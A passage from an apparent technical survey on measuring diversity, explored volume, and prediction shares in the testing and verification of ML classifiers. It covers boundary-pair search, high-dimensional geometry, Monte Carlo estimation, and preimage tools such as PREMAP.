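where σ sets the width of the hills. The score works like an effective number of tests. With σ = 0.1, the suite at 0, 0, 1 and 1 scores 1.98, or about two tests, and the evenly spaced suite scores 3.57. Ban and colleagues prove that the measure meets all three requirements, and they give a fast approximation for any number of dimensions. Adding a new test always raises the score. A tester still has to choose σ, though. With σ = 1, the same two suites score 1.45 and 1.49, so the measure barely separates them.

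### Spreading pairs along a boundary

Dobslaw and Feldt built a measure of spread into ML-BSA, their search for pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Each round starts with a pair of training inputs from two randomly chosen classes. Differential evolution, an optimisation method, creates ten slightly different versions of this pair and varies them to raise the program derivative. If the two inputs aren't close enough together after three seconds, the tool drops the pair.

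ML-BSA then decides whether to keep the new pair. It holds a set B of fixed size and scores it by

div(B) = (1/|B|) · Σ_b [d(b, b₁) + d(b, b₂)],

where b₁ and b₂ are the two pairs nearest to pair b. The tool finds the pair with the smallest sum, which is the most crowded one, and puts the new pair in its place. It keeps the change only if div(B) rises.

Dobslaw and Feldt tested the rule on the two-input classifier (called synth in the table) and six public datasets, leaving out columns of unordered categories. For each dataset they trained a decision tree of depth 7, which reaches a prediction after at most seven conditions. They ran the tool ten times with sets of 10 pairs and sets of 20. The table gives the mean distance to the two nearest pairs and its standard deviation.

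| Dataset | Inputs used | Classes | 10 pairs, no rule | 10 pairs, rule | 20 pairs, no rule | 20 pairs, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| synth | 2 | 2 | 4.31 ± 2.84 | 7.56 ± 1.3 | 2.54 ± 1.99 | 4.13 ± 0.68 |
| iris | 4 | 3 | 2.23 ± 0.79 | 5.22 ± 0.22 | 1.84 ± 0.78 | 3.91 ± 0.24 |
| titanic | 6 | 2 | 98.64 ± 125.92 | 186.88 ± 21.0 | 54.21 ± 71.16 | 112.02 ± 10.29 |
| car | 6 | 4 | 3.61 ± 0.93 | 6.08 ± 0.23 | 2.95 ± 0.83 | 4.76 ± 0.19 |
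| wine | 13 | 3 | 229.37 ± 197.14 | 360.37 ± 66.29 | 113.24 ± 87.3 | 215.12 ± 36.06 |
| heart | 13 | 2 | 104.09 ± 56.93 | 246.51 ± 17.66 | 81.65 ± 50.36 | 175.48 ± 14.03 |
| adult | 7 | 2 | 216,030 ± 272,331 | 373,263 ± 73,218 | 118,095 ± 152,759 | 189,092 ± 31,943 |

The rule raised the distance in all 14 comparisons, by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.4. This was almost guaranteed, because ML-BSA accepts a change only if it raises the quantity shown in the table. The tool also ran for 2,000 rounds with the rule, but without it kept only the first 10 or 20 pairs it found. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether this rule is better than another way of choosing from 2,000 candidates. The extra running time hardly mattered here, as each run took only seconds.

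The standard deviation also fell in every comparison, which Dobslaw and Feldt interpret as a more even spread. That is reasonable, but the formula can score duplicated tests higher than evenly spaced ones, because a test with one duplicate has a neighbour at distance 0 and its second neighbour can be far away. On the line from 0 to 1, ten tests placed in pairs at five evenly spaced points score 0.25 with a standard deviation of zero, while ten evenly spaced tests score 0.244.

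Dobslaw and Feldt's plots of the two-input classifier are better evidence. They show that the pairs found with the rule leave smaller gaps along the curve. Their attempt to draw the four-dimensional iris boundary in two dimensions was inconclusive. Where the boundary is known, measuring its longest stretch without a pair would be a more independent test, since the search doesn't optimise that length directly.

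### Columns with different scales

The distances for adult are about 48,000 to 97,000 times those for iris, but its pairs aren't necessarily better spread. Dobslaw and Feldt calculate Euclidean distance in each dataset's original units, so a column with values in the hundreds of thousands can outweigh all the others. Pairs that are far apart in that column could be nearly identical in the other six.

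The choice of units also affects where the pairs go. In the two-input classifier, y spans 40 units and x only 6. In these units, about half the length of the boundary curve lies between x = 2 and x = 3, where y climbs from 0 to 25. A search that spaces pairs evenly along the curve will therefore put about half of them in the right-hand sixth of the box. Rescaling both axes to run from 0 to 1 reduces that stretch to less than 40% of the curve's length.

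Aghababaeyan and colleagues rescale every feature so that its minimum becomes 0 and its maximum 1. The minimum and maximum need to come from the same reference data for every suite. If each suite uses its own, rescaling will stretch tests between 0.4 and 0.6 across the whole range, and they will score as well as tests that really cover it. A single extreme value can also push all the others close together.

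### Pixels or learned features

Distances computed from raw pixels can be a poor guide to how similar two images look to people. For example, a picture might show the digit 1 as a white line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, with black as 0 and white as 1. Moving the line one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, so the Euclidean distance is √40, or about 6.3. Erasing the line changes only 20 pixels, a distance of about 4.5, so the original is closer to a blank image than to the same digit moved by one pixel.

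How much this matters depends on the images. *Expressive Score-Based Priors for Distribution Matching with Geometry-Preserving Regularization* (2025) compares distances within classes to distances between classes. Pixel distances separated the two well on two collections of digits, although distances between learned features did better. On CelebA, face photographs grouped here by hair colour, pixel distances separated them poorly.

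Testers therefore often pass images through a network trained on another task and measure distances between its internal values. Aghababaeyan and colleagues use VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses ResNet, also trained on ImageNet. The measure then depends on the features that network learned. If VGG-16 extracts the same features from two images, geometric diversity counts them as duplicates, even if the classifier under test treats them differently.

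### Distances in many dimensions

In high-dimensional spaces, random points are nearly the same distance apart. Two random points in a square with sides of length 1 are 0.52 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so some pairs are much closer than others. In a cube with 784 dimensions, one for each MNIST pixel, the average is 11.4 but the standard deviation is still 0.24, about 2% of the average. A small percentage difference between two suites can therefore be meaningful in pixel space. Comparing each suite with an equally large random sample of real images helps to interpret the difference.

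Dispersion is almost useless in a space with this many dimensions. A single test at the centre of the 784-dimensional unit cube is 14 away from every corner, so the dispersion is 14. Even the best arrangement of a million tests could not bring it below 13.7. The remaining gaps mostly contain images that look like random noise, which a tester has no reason to cover.

Static also scores high on mean pairwise distance. Two images of random black and white pixels differ in about half their 784 pixels, which puts them a Euclidean distance of about 19.8 apart. Handwritten digits share a mostly black background, so they are much closer together. Maximising the distance between raw pixels therefore rewards a generator for producing invalid inputs.

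Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the distances between them differ more from one another than the distances between random points do. Using learned features also helps, but Aghababaeyan and colleagues still use 512 of them.

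## How can the explored volume be estimated?

To estimate the explored volume, a tester first has to choose a rule for how much of the input space each test represents, because a finite set of points has no volume. Different rules give very different estimates for the same tests.

### Four rules for what a test represents

Suppose there are n tests in d dimensions, and x_ik is the k-th coordinate of test i. The bounding box is the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes that contains all the tests. Its volume is the product of the ranges:

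V_box = Π_k (max_i x_ik − min_i x_ik).

The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the tests:

hull = { Σ_i α_i x_i : α_i ≥ 0, Σ_i α_i = 1 }.

In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the tests.

Under the ball rule, each test represents everything within a distance r of it. The explored volume is the volume of the union of these balls, which counts overlaps once:

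V_balls = vol( ∪_i { z : ‖z − x_i‖ ≤ r } ).

Under the grid rule, a test represents the whole cell it falls in:

V_cells = (number of filled cells) × (volume of one cell).

The two-input classifier's box is 6 wide and 40 high, so its area is 240. The table applies the rules to four tests at the box's corners, with 48 cells, each 1 wide and 5 high, and balls of radius 1. In the last column, ε is the relative error the tester will accept.

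| Rule | Explored area | Share of the box | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 240 | 100% | proportional to nd |
| Convex hull | 240 | 100% | about n log n in two dimensions, impractical to compute exactly in many |
| Balls of radius 1 | 3.14 | 1.3% | about nd/ε² by random sampling |
| Filled cells | 20 | 8.3% | proportional to nd |

The 100% for the bounding box means only that the tests reach both ends of each axis. Two tests at opposite corners, (−3, −10) and (3, 30), would also score 100%, although their convex hull is a line with no area. The 100% for the hull means that every input in the box is a weighted average of the tests, even if no test is nearby. The faulty disc around (−1, 20) lies inside both shapes, so it counts as explored under both rules.

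The 1.3% for the balls is the share of the box that lies within 1 unit of a test. Three quarters of each corner ball falls outside the box and doesn't count, so a single test in the middle would score the same as all four corner tests. The 8.3% for the grid means that 4 of the 48 cells contain a test. With the earlier grid of 24 cells, the same tests scored 17%.

When expressed as shares of a fixed region, all four volumes meet the three conditions that Kim and colleagues set for a coverage score: they never fall as tests are added, they don't depend on the order of the tests, and they have a known maximum. The rules don't use the classifier, so the same tests have the same explored volume whether the classifier is good or broken.

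The hull is the hardest shape to measure in many dimensions. *Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects* (Bringmann and Friedrich, 2008) notes that computing the exact volume of a polytope from a list of its corners is #P-hard. This puts it among the hardest counting problems, for which no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows.

Random walks inside the shape can be used to approximate its volume. Banerjee, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies*, cite a method whose computation grows as d³R²/r², where R is the radius of a ball around the shape and r the radius of a ball inside it. They add that the walks needed for a guaranteed result are prohibitively long, so practical tools cut them short and lose the guarantee.

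### Estimating a union by random sampling

Balls can overlap in complicated ways, so testers usually need a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one based on random sampling. The simplest method draws m random points from a region of volume V_R and finds the share p̂ that lie within r of at least one test. The estimate and its standard error are

V̂ = V_R · p̂ and SE = V_R · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / m ).

For the four corner tests, about 131 of 10,000 random points would land in a ball, which gives an area of 3.14 with a standard error of 0.27. Reducing the error to 1% of the area would take about 750,000 points. Each point takes little computation because the classifier doesn't have to run on it, but it must still be compared with the tests.

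This method fails when the balls fill a tiny share of the region. If the share is one in a hundred million, a sample of a million points will probably contain no hits.

Sampling inside the balls avoids the problem. The method picks a ball with probability proportional to its volume, picks a random point in that ball, and counts the number k of balls that contain the point. If S is the sum of all the ball volumes and s is the standard deviation of the values of 1/k, then

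V̂ = S · mean(1/k) and SE = S · s / √m.

For example, two tests at (0, −8.1) and (0, −7.9) have balls of radius 1 that mostly overlap. The sum S is 6.28, and about 87% of the sampled points lie in both balls. The mean of 1/k is therefore 0.564, and the area is 3.54. With 1,000 points, the standard error is 0.03. Drawing the 1,000 points from the whole box instead would give a standard error of 0.92. (If part of a ball lies outside the region, points sampled there count as zero.)

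Finding k exactly requires checking all n balls. Bringmann and Friedrich instead pick balls at random until one contains the point, which takes n/k tries on average. They adapted this method from a counting algorithm by Karp, Luby and Madras. If the answers about each ball are exact, their algorithm needs about 17n/ε² tries to get within a relative error of ε with probability at least 3/4. For 1,000 tests and an error of 5%, that is about 7 million tries.

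This can't be improved much for shapes in general. *Approximating Klee's Measure Problem and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation* (Bringmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) proves that an algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to n/ε² if it can only ask for a shape's volume, a random point in it, or whether it contains a given point. Halving the error therefore quadruples the number of queries.

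A tester could give each test a small box instead of a ball, since algorithms can exploit the simple shape of boxes. But the best exact method Bringmann and colleagues cite takes about n^(d/2) steps for n boxes in d > 2 dimensions, or 10^15 steps for 1,000 boxes in 10 dimensions. Their own approximation is much faster in low dimensions, but its running time includes the factor (log n)^(2d+1), which also grows quickly with d.

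### What happens in many dimensions

A ball that just fits inside a cube fills a share of the cube equal to

π^(d/2) / ( 2^d · (d/2)! )

when d is even. This is 79% in 2 dimensions, 0.25% in 10 and about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ in 20. In MNIST's 784 dimensions, it is about 10⁻⁸⁸⁹, because the ball touches every face of the cube but comes nowhere near the corners.

The ball rule is therefore extremely sensitive to the radius. In the 784-dimensional unit cube, a ball of radius 7.7 around a single test at the centre contains about 0.2% of the volume, while one of radius 8.5 contains more than 99.9%, because nearly all points in the cube are about 8.1 from the centre. A tester could report nearly any share of the volume as explored by changing the radius by a few percent.

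The hull has the opposite problem, because no realistic number of tests can make it large. Elekes (1986) proved in *A geometric inequality and the complexity of computing volume* that the hull of n points in a d-dimensional ball fills at most n/2^d of the ball. For a million tests in 784 dimensions, this bound is about 10⁻²³⁰. To fill even 1% of the ball, a tester would need at least 10²³⁴ tests.

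To prove the bound, we take the centre of the large ball as the origin and, for each test x_i, consider the small ball whose diameter runs from the origin to x_i. Its radius is at most half that of the large ball, so its volume is at most 1/2^d of the large ball's. These n small balls together contain the hull. If a point y in the hull were outside all of them, then x_i · y would be less than ‖y‖² for every test. But y is a weighted average of the tests, so averaging these inequalities with the same weights would give ‖y‖² < ‖y‖², which is impossible.

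Elekes's theorem gives no useful limit when the inputs are images with pixel values from 0 to 1, which fill a cube. The smallest ball around the 784-dimensional cube has about 10²⁴⁵ times its volume, so the theorem only limits the hull's volume to about 10¹⁵ times the cube's. *An Entropy Bound for Mean Dimension of Open Covers* (2026) includes a more useful lemma, which states that for any positive whole number t, M^t balls of radius √(d/4t) can cover the hull of M points in a d-dimensional unit cube. With a million tests and t = 28, the total volume of these balls is at most about 10⁻¹⁵² times the cube's.

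Placing tests at the corners makes the hull as large as possible, but the cube has 2^784 corners. *Threshold for the expected measure of the convex hull of random points* (2023) includes a result for corners chosen at random. When the number of dimensions d is large, the hull goes from filling almost none of the cube to almost all of it at around e^(0.193d) tests, which is about 10⁶⁶ for 784 dimensions.

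Using a grid is no better. If we split each axis of the cube just once, we get 2^784 cells, and a million tests can fill at most a million of them, which is again about 10⁻²³⁰ of the total.

### New images fall outside the hull

A nearly empty hull might still be useful if it contained the images that people actually produce. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) measured how many test images from standard collections lie in the hull of the training images. They used small patches and shrunken versions of the images, and found that the share inside the hull fell roughly exponentially as the number of pixels increased, becoming negligible well before the full image size.

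Learned features helped only when very few were used. Balestriero and colleagues passed images from three collections through a network trained on ImageNet and picked some of its 512 output features at random. With 10 features, between 90% and 95% of the test images were inside the hull, depending on the collection. The share fell to between 21% and 52% with 20 features, and to between 0% and 14% with 30.

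Real images vary in fewer ways than they have pixels, but new images can still fall outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues generated points along a single curve that bends through many dimensions. Although one number determines each point's position on the curve, the number of points needed for the hull to contain new ones grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bends through. But when all the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions around it did not change the number needed.

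New images can be outside the hull without being far from it. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull of its training set. He measured each test image's distance to the hull by finding the closest weighted average of training images, which doesn't require computing a volume. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 from the hull, while two training images are 4,838 apart on average.

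Whether test inputs lie inside the hull can also depend on the layer. Yousefzadeh found all CIFAR-10 test images outside the hull even in a late layer with 64 dimensions. But in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) found most test samples inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. He also found that measures of an input's closeness to the training data track accuracy better than whether it lies in the hull.

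Testers have good reason not to use the hull as the border of the explored region, because in two dimensions it can include large untested areas, and in hundreds of dimensions it excludes ordinary images that the classifier handles well.

### Log-volume

The simplest way to handle tiny volumes is to report their logarithms. For a bounding box, the logarithm of the volume is the sum of the logarithms of the side lengths. If a suite spans 0.30 of the range in each of 784 dimensions, its box has a volume of about 10⁻⁴¹⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, but the logarithm is about −410, which a computer can represent easily.

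Logarithms also make differences easier to interpret. A second suite that spans 0.33 in each dimension has a bounding box about 10³² times as large, although it reaches only 10% farther along each axis. Dividing the logarithm by d and converting back gives the typical side length, 0.30 for the first suite and 0.33 for the second, which shows the 10% difference directly.

This takes almost no computation, but the bounding box's volume still includes its empty middle. If one pixel is black in every test, the box has no width in that dimension, so its volume is zero and the logarithm is undefined. The hull has the same problem, and its volume is also zero whenever there are fewer than d + 1 tests. A suite of 784 MNIST images therefore has a hull volume of zero, however varied the images are.

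### Volume in fewer dimensions

Another remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions before measuring. Neelofar and Aleti (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI*, do this for simulated tests of self-driving cars. They describe each driving scenario by a set of features, group similar features and take one from each group. They then choose the combination that best predicts whether a scenario fails, and project the scenarios onto a plane. The projection tries to preserve both the features and the outcomes:

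minimise ‖F − BZ‖² + ‖Y − CZ‖², with Z = AF.

Here F contains the features, Y the outcomes and Z the positions on the plane. A, B and C are the matrices to fit. Neelofar and Aleti report the area occupied by all the tests and the area where most of the tests fail.

These areas correlated strongly with the number of bugs detected, while the other diversity measures tested had zero, weak or inconsistent correlations. This is encouraging, but the second area is drawn around failing tests, so we should expect it to grow with the number of failures. The projection also uses the test outcomes, which makes it less independent of the failures than a measure based only on inputs.

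Reducing dimensions can hide gaps. For example, a row of tests along the bottom edge of the two-input classifier's box covers the whole x axis. If we keep only x, the suite looks complete, although it leaves almost all of the box untested.

More sophisticated reductions have similar problems. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular techniques to reduce all the corners of high-dimensional cubes to two dimensions. No corner of a cube lies in the hull of the others, but in every resulting picture some corners appeared to.

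As with rescaling, testers need to fit the reduction to the same reference data for every suite, or the areas will be measured on different axes. They can also use measurable properties of the inputs, such as the slant of a digit, as the axes of a grid, which keeps the meaning of each cell clear.

### Volume relative to a fixed region

Dividing the explored volume by the volume of a fixed region gives the share of that region explored. For the bounding box and the hull, this share does not depend on the units of each axis, because rescaling an axis changes both volumes by the same factor. The same is true of a grid if its cells are rescaled with the axis.

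A ball's shape relative to the box depends on how the axes are scaled. With the two-input classifier's axes in their original units, a ball of radius 1 reaches a sixth of the way across the box but only a fortieth of the way up it. If both axes are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a ball reaches equally far along each, and four corner balls of radius 0.1 cover 3.1% of the box. No radius in the original units gives balls of that shape.

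The fixed region can be a region of failures. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, start from one failing input and search outwards for others near the edge of the failing region. They step in a chosen direction until the program stops failing, then go back and forth in smaller steps. Finally, they compute

ratio = (volume of the hull of the failing inputs found) / (volume of the true failure region).

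Huang and colleagues' simplest method begins by searching in both directions along each axis. If the failure region is a ball and the search starts at its centre, the first 2d inputs found at the edge, where d is the number of dimensions, give a ratio of 64% in two dimensions, 32% in three and 14% in four. In their simulations with up to 1,000 such inputs, the ratio also fell as the number of dimensions increased. For some long, thin regions, it was below 10%.

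They can calculate the ratio because they know the true failure region, which a tester normally doesn't. The ratio can also exceed 100% if the region isn't convex, because the hull then includes inputs that don't fail. Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain*, face a similar problem when they infer whole regions from single bad inputs to network-management algorithms. They check each region by sampling inputs inside and outside it and testing whether the algorithm performs worse inside.

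For image classifiers, the cube of all possible images is a poor fixed region because most of those images are noise, and nobody can measure the volume of the valid part. A practical alternative is to replace the random points in the Monte Carlo estimate with m real images that the tool hasn't used. The share p̂ of these images within r of a test has the same standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/m). It measures how much of the ordinary data lies near a test, rather than a volume. This method requires fresh images, and it can't measure coverage of the kinds of valid image missing from them.

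### Comparing two tools

Two tools' explored volumes are comparable only if both are computed with the same rule and settings. Reports therefore need to state the region, the scaling of each axis, any projection or learned features, and whether the volume includes parts of balls outside the region. In the running example, the corner balls cover 3.14 units inside the box but 12.57 in total.

The radius or cell size matters just as much. Increasing the radius of the corner balls from 1 to 2 raises their share of the box from 1.3% to 5.2%. In d dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies each ball's volume by 2^d. Reporting results for several radii shows whether one tool is ahead at all of them or only at a favorable one.

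The number of tests is also essential, because a tool can raise its score just by running longer. With balls of radius 1, ten random tests cover about 11% of the two-input classifier's box on average, and a hundred cover about 70%. If one tool returns 100 tests and the other 1,000, a tester can draw many random sets of 100 from the larger suite and average their volumes. For Monte Carlo estimates, the difference between the tools should also be large compared with the standard errors.

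## What share of the input space receives a given prediction?

An explored volume is easier to judge against the size of the region the search was meant to reach. In the two-input classifier, class 0 fills 48 of the box's 240 square units, so tests whose balls cover 3 units of class 0 have reached about 6% of it. Testers of a real classifier don't know a class's volume in advance, but they can estimate it from random inputs or, if they have access to the network's weights, prove bounds on it.

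### Preimages and quantitative properties

The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that the classifier maps to it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, restrict the inputs to a bounded region X, which gives

f_X⁻¹(O) = { x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ O }.

Here O is a set of outputs, such as all those in which class 1 has the highest score. A quantitative property states that the preimage fills at least a share p of the region:

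vol(f_X⁻¹(O)) / vol(X) ≥ p.

In the running example, the area above the curve is the integral of 30 − g(x) from −3 to 3, which is 180 + 12 = 192. Class 1 therefore fills exactly 80% of the box, so the property holds for p = 0.8 but not for p = 0.81.

Preimages also describe failures if every input in X has the same correct answer. For example, Zhang and colleagues examine an aircraft collision-avoidance network in situations where the correct advice is always "clear of conflict". The preimage of that advice contains the inputs the network classifies correctly, and the rest of X is the failure region.

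### Estimating the share from random inputs

The simplest method is a Monte Carlo estimate, as for explored volume, but p̂ is now the share of n random inputs from X that receive the prediction. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this estimate is off by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To keep that chance below δ, we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

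For an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. This gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 samples after rounding up.

With 18,445 random inputs to the two-input classifier, we expect 14,756 to land in class 1, with a standard deviation of 54. An error of at least one percentage point, or about 184 inputs, would be about 3.4 standard deviations and has a probability of about 0.07%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a larger sample size than this case needs because it has to hold for every possible p. If we knew that p was about 0.8, the normal approximation would require only about 6,150 samples.

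The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, so 18,445 samples are enough whether the classifier takes two inputs or 784 pixels. But the error is absolute, so an estimate accurate to one percentage point is too coarse to measure a failure region that fills a millionth of the space.

### The rule of three

If n random inputs produce no failures, a failure region may still exist. The probability that all n inputs miss a region occupying a share p of the input space is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that n random tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure share is below 3/n.

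Suppose the faulty disc around (−1, 20) has a radius of 0.1, so it fills 0.013% of the box. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure share. That bound is correct, but the tests had a 68% chance of missing the disc. A 95% chance of hitting it at least once requires about 22,900 tests.

The rule requires independent random draws from the region. A search-based tool chooses its tests by their fitness, so the tests may all lie in one small part of the region, and 3,000 of them without a failure do not justify the same conclusion.

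### Splitting a rare event into common ones

If the failure share is a billionth, random sampling needs about a billion runs to find one failure. In 2019, Webb and colleagues applied adaptive multilevel splitting to this problem for neural networks. The method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It requires a score that rises as an input gets closer to failing, such as the probability of the most probable wrong class minus that of the right class.

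The method starts with, say, 1,000 random inputs and sorts them by score. It sets a level that the best tenth exceed, discards the other 900 and copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again. It then moves each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level, so that the copies spread out over the region above it. The next round sets a higher level in the same way. When a tenth or more of the copies are failures, the method stops. After K levels, the estimate is

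p̂ = 0.1^K × (share of the final copies that fail).

Suppose a copy of the two-input classifier fails on every input at least 34 units below the curve. These inputs form a tiny wedge in the bottom right corner of the box. The score is an input's depth below the curve, which a tester can compute from the probability of class 0. An ideal run would produce the following levels.

| Round | Depth below the curve | Share of the box at least this deep |
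|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 10% |
| 2 | 22.6 | 1% |
| 3 | 31.0 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 33.7 | 0.01% |
| End | 34 | 0.006% |

About 60% of the final copies would fail, so the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.6, or 0.006%. If each copy takes ten steps per round, splitting needs about 41,000 runs of the classifier. The estimate's relative standard error would be about 19% if the steps made the copies fully independent. Plain sampling would need about 455,000 runs for the same precision. For a share of one in a trillion, splitting would need about 120,000 runs, while plain sampling would need trillions.

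In practice the copies are never fully independent, so the error is larger than calculated here. A bigger risk is that the score leads the method away from the failures, as the probability does with the faulty disc. The method will miss the disc unless some of the first 1,000 inputs fall inside it.

### Bounding a network with straight lines

Sampling can never prove that every input in a region gets the same prediction, so a proof requires the network's weights. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) divides methods for proving this into forward analysis, which starts from a set of inputs and bounds the outputs, and backward analysis, which starts from an output and looks for its preimage, the inputs that lead to it.

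PREMAP, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built, does this for networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If the number h entering the neuron is always positive or always negative within the region, the neuron follows a single straight line. If h can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, its output has a kink at zero, and PREMAP encloses it between two straight lines:

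αh ≤ max(h, 0) ≤ u(h − l) / (u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. By substituting these lines layer by layer, PREMAP obtains a linear function of the input that never exceeds the network's score. Wherever this lower bound is at least zero, the true score must be too. The inputs that satisfy the condition form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, that lies entirely inside the preimage.

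Two neurons from an example network in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's survey are enough to show the steps. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the neurons are

z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and z₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

Suppose a classifier returns class A when 2z₂ − z₁ ≥ 0, which is true for two thirds of the square. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ run from −2 to 2, so z₁ is at most 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1. With α = 1, z₂ is at least x₁ − x₂. Together these bounds give

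2z₂ − z₁ ≥ 1.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ − 1.

The right-hand side is at least zero on an area of 1.2, and class A's true area is 2.67, so one polytope covers 45% of the preimage. With α = 0, the polytope would cover nothing, so PREMAP adjusts α to make it as large as possible.

Next, we split the square along x₁ + x₂ = 0 so that the first neuron has no kink in either half. In the lower half, z₁ is 0 and z₂ is never negative, so the whole half, with an area of 2, belongs to class A. In the upper half, z₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, and the bound becomes x₁ − 3x₂ ≥ 0, which holds on an area of 0.67. The two polytopes have a total area of 2.67 and cover the entire preimage.

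Real networks need many more splits. PREMAP always splits the part with the largest estimated gap between the preimage and its polytope. It can halve the range of one input, which works well with few inputs, or cut at the kink in a neuron's activation function, which works better for images. The parts don't overlap, so PREMAP can add their volumes. Zhang and colleagues prove that a split never makes the total volume smaller if the tool keeps the bounding parameters fixed. A user can stop at any time and still have a valid result.

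PREMAP can use upper bounds instead of lower ones to enclose the preimage from outside. The preimage's volume then lies between the two totals.

### How much PREMAP can cover

In Zhang and colleagues' smallest task, a network assigns each position in a square to one of four parking lots. For the first lot, a method that computes the exact preimage took 3,111 seconds and returned 10 polytopes. PREMAP covered 95.7% of the preimage with 4 polytopes in 1.1 seconds. Each run in the table stopped when it reached its target (90% for the first two tasks and 75% for the digits) or a maximum number of splits.

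| Task | Inputs that vary | Share of the preimage covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, average of four lots | 2 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, average of nine networks | 3 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| MNIST digit, every pixel changed by up to 0.07 | 784 | 75.6% | 29 s |
| MNIST digit, every pixel changed by up to 0.09 | 784 | 75.1% | 366 s |
| MNIST digit, any content in a 4 × 4 patch at the centre | 16 | 42.7% | 514 s |

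The number of inputs that vary is a poor guide to the difficulty. Changing all 784 pixels slightly was easier than changing 16 pixels freely, because larger changes leave more neurons with a kink inside the region. The digit results describe small neighbourhoods of single images, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, not the whole input space.

A share can be more informative than a yes-or-no verdict. For a network that balances a pole on a cart, a leading verification tool correctly reported that the right action was not guaranteed everywhere in a region. PREMAP found two polytopes that cover 94.9% of the preimage, the part of the region where the right action is guaranteed. In the collision-avoidance situations, PREMAP took 5.6 seconds to find polytopes that fill 90.8% of the region, so inputs that get the wrong advice can fill at most about 9% of it.

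The "about" is necessary because only part of this result is proved. PREMAP proves that every input in its polytopes gets the prediction, but it estimates the polytopes' volumes from random samples, since computing them exactly takes a lot of computation. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) add confidence intervals to these estimates in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. With 2,000 samples for each part, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide on most of their tasks.

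### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, which have many neurons because they apply the same small filters across the whole image. In the networks that Björklund and colleagues test, the first layer alone has 28,800 neurons, any of which might have to be split.

Their tool, PREMAP2, prioritises splitting neurons whose straight-line bounds are loosest, whereas PREMAP prioritises those that divide its random samples evenly. After a split, PREMAP2 also tightens the bounds on earlier layers. PREMAP draws its samples only once, so each split leaves fewer for each part, but PREMAP2 draws more when a part has too few. PREMAP2 also skips the compute-intensive optimisation for parts in which no sample gets the prediction.

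Björklund and colleagues placed patches of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels at random positions on traffic-sign photographs and allowed any colours inside them. Each tool had ten minutes to cover 90% of the preimage. On convolutional networks, PREMAP2 succeeded in 70% of cases and averaged 204 seconds per run, while an adapted version of PREMAP succeeded in 36% and averaged 392 seconds. These averages include the runs that hit the time limit. On fully connected networks, PREMAP2 succeeded in 85% of cases and the adapted PREMAP in 50%.

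When Björklund and colleagues switched off one improvement at a time, the new way of choosing neurons made the most difference. Tightening the earlier bounds helped only slightly, because the tightening itself takes time, particularly on convolutional networks. The largest of these patches has only 36 pixels, or 108 colour values, and the rest of the photograph stays fixed.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

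A ReLU network is linear within any region where no neuron crosses its kink, so the preimage of a prediction within that region is a polytope. An exact method has to go through every such region. Each collision-avoidance network has 21 neurons, and each neuron can be on either side of its kink, which allows up to 2²¹ combinations, or about two million. Most never occur because the networks have so few inputs, but the exact method still took 6,363 seconds on average and returned 131 polytopes.

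*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, like computing the exact volume of a convex hull. Intuitively, a ReLU network can encode a logical formula, so measuring its preimage is at least as hard as counting the formula's solutions.

Their method, RF-ProVe, gives up certainty. It labels 20,000 random inputs with the classifier and trains many small decision trees on them. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe takes the boxes that contain only inputs with the desired prediction. It then draws

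n = ln δ / ln R

fresh inputs from each box and keeps the box only if they all get that prediction. This is the exact form of the rule of three. A box in which less than a share R gets the prediction passes with a probability below δ. Marzari and colleagues set R to 0.995 and δ to 0.001, which requires 1,379 inputs per box.

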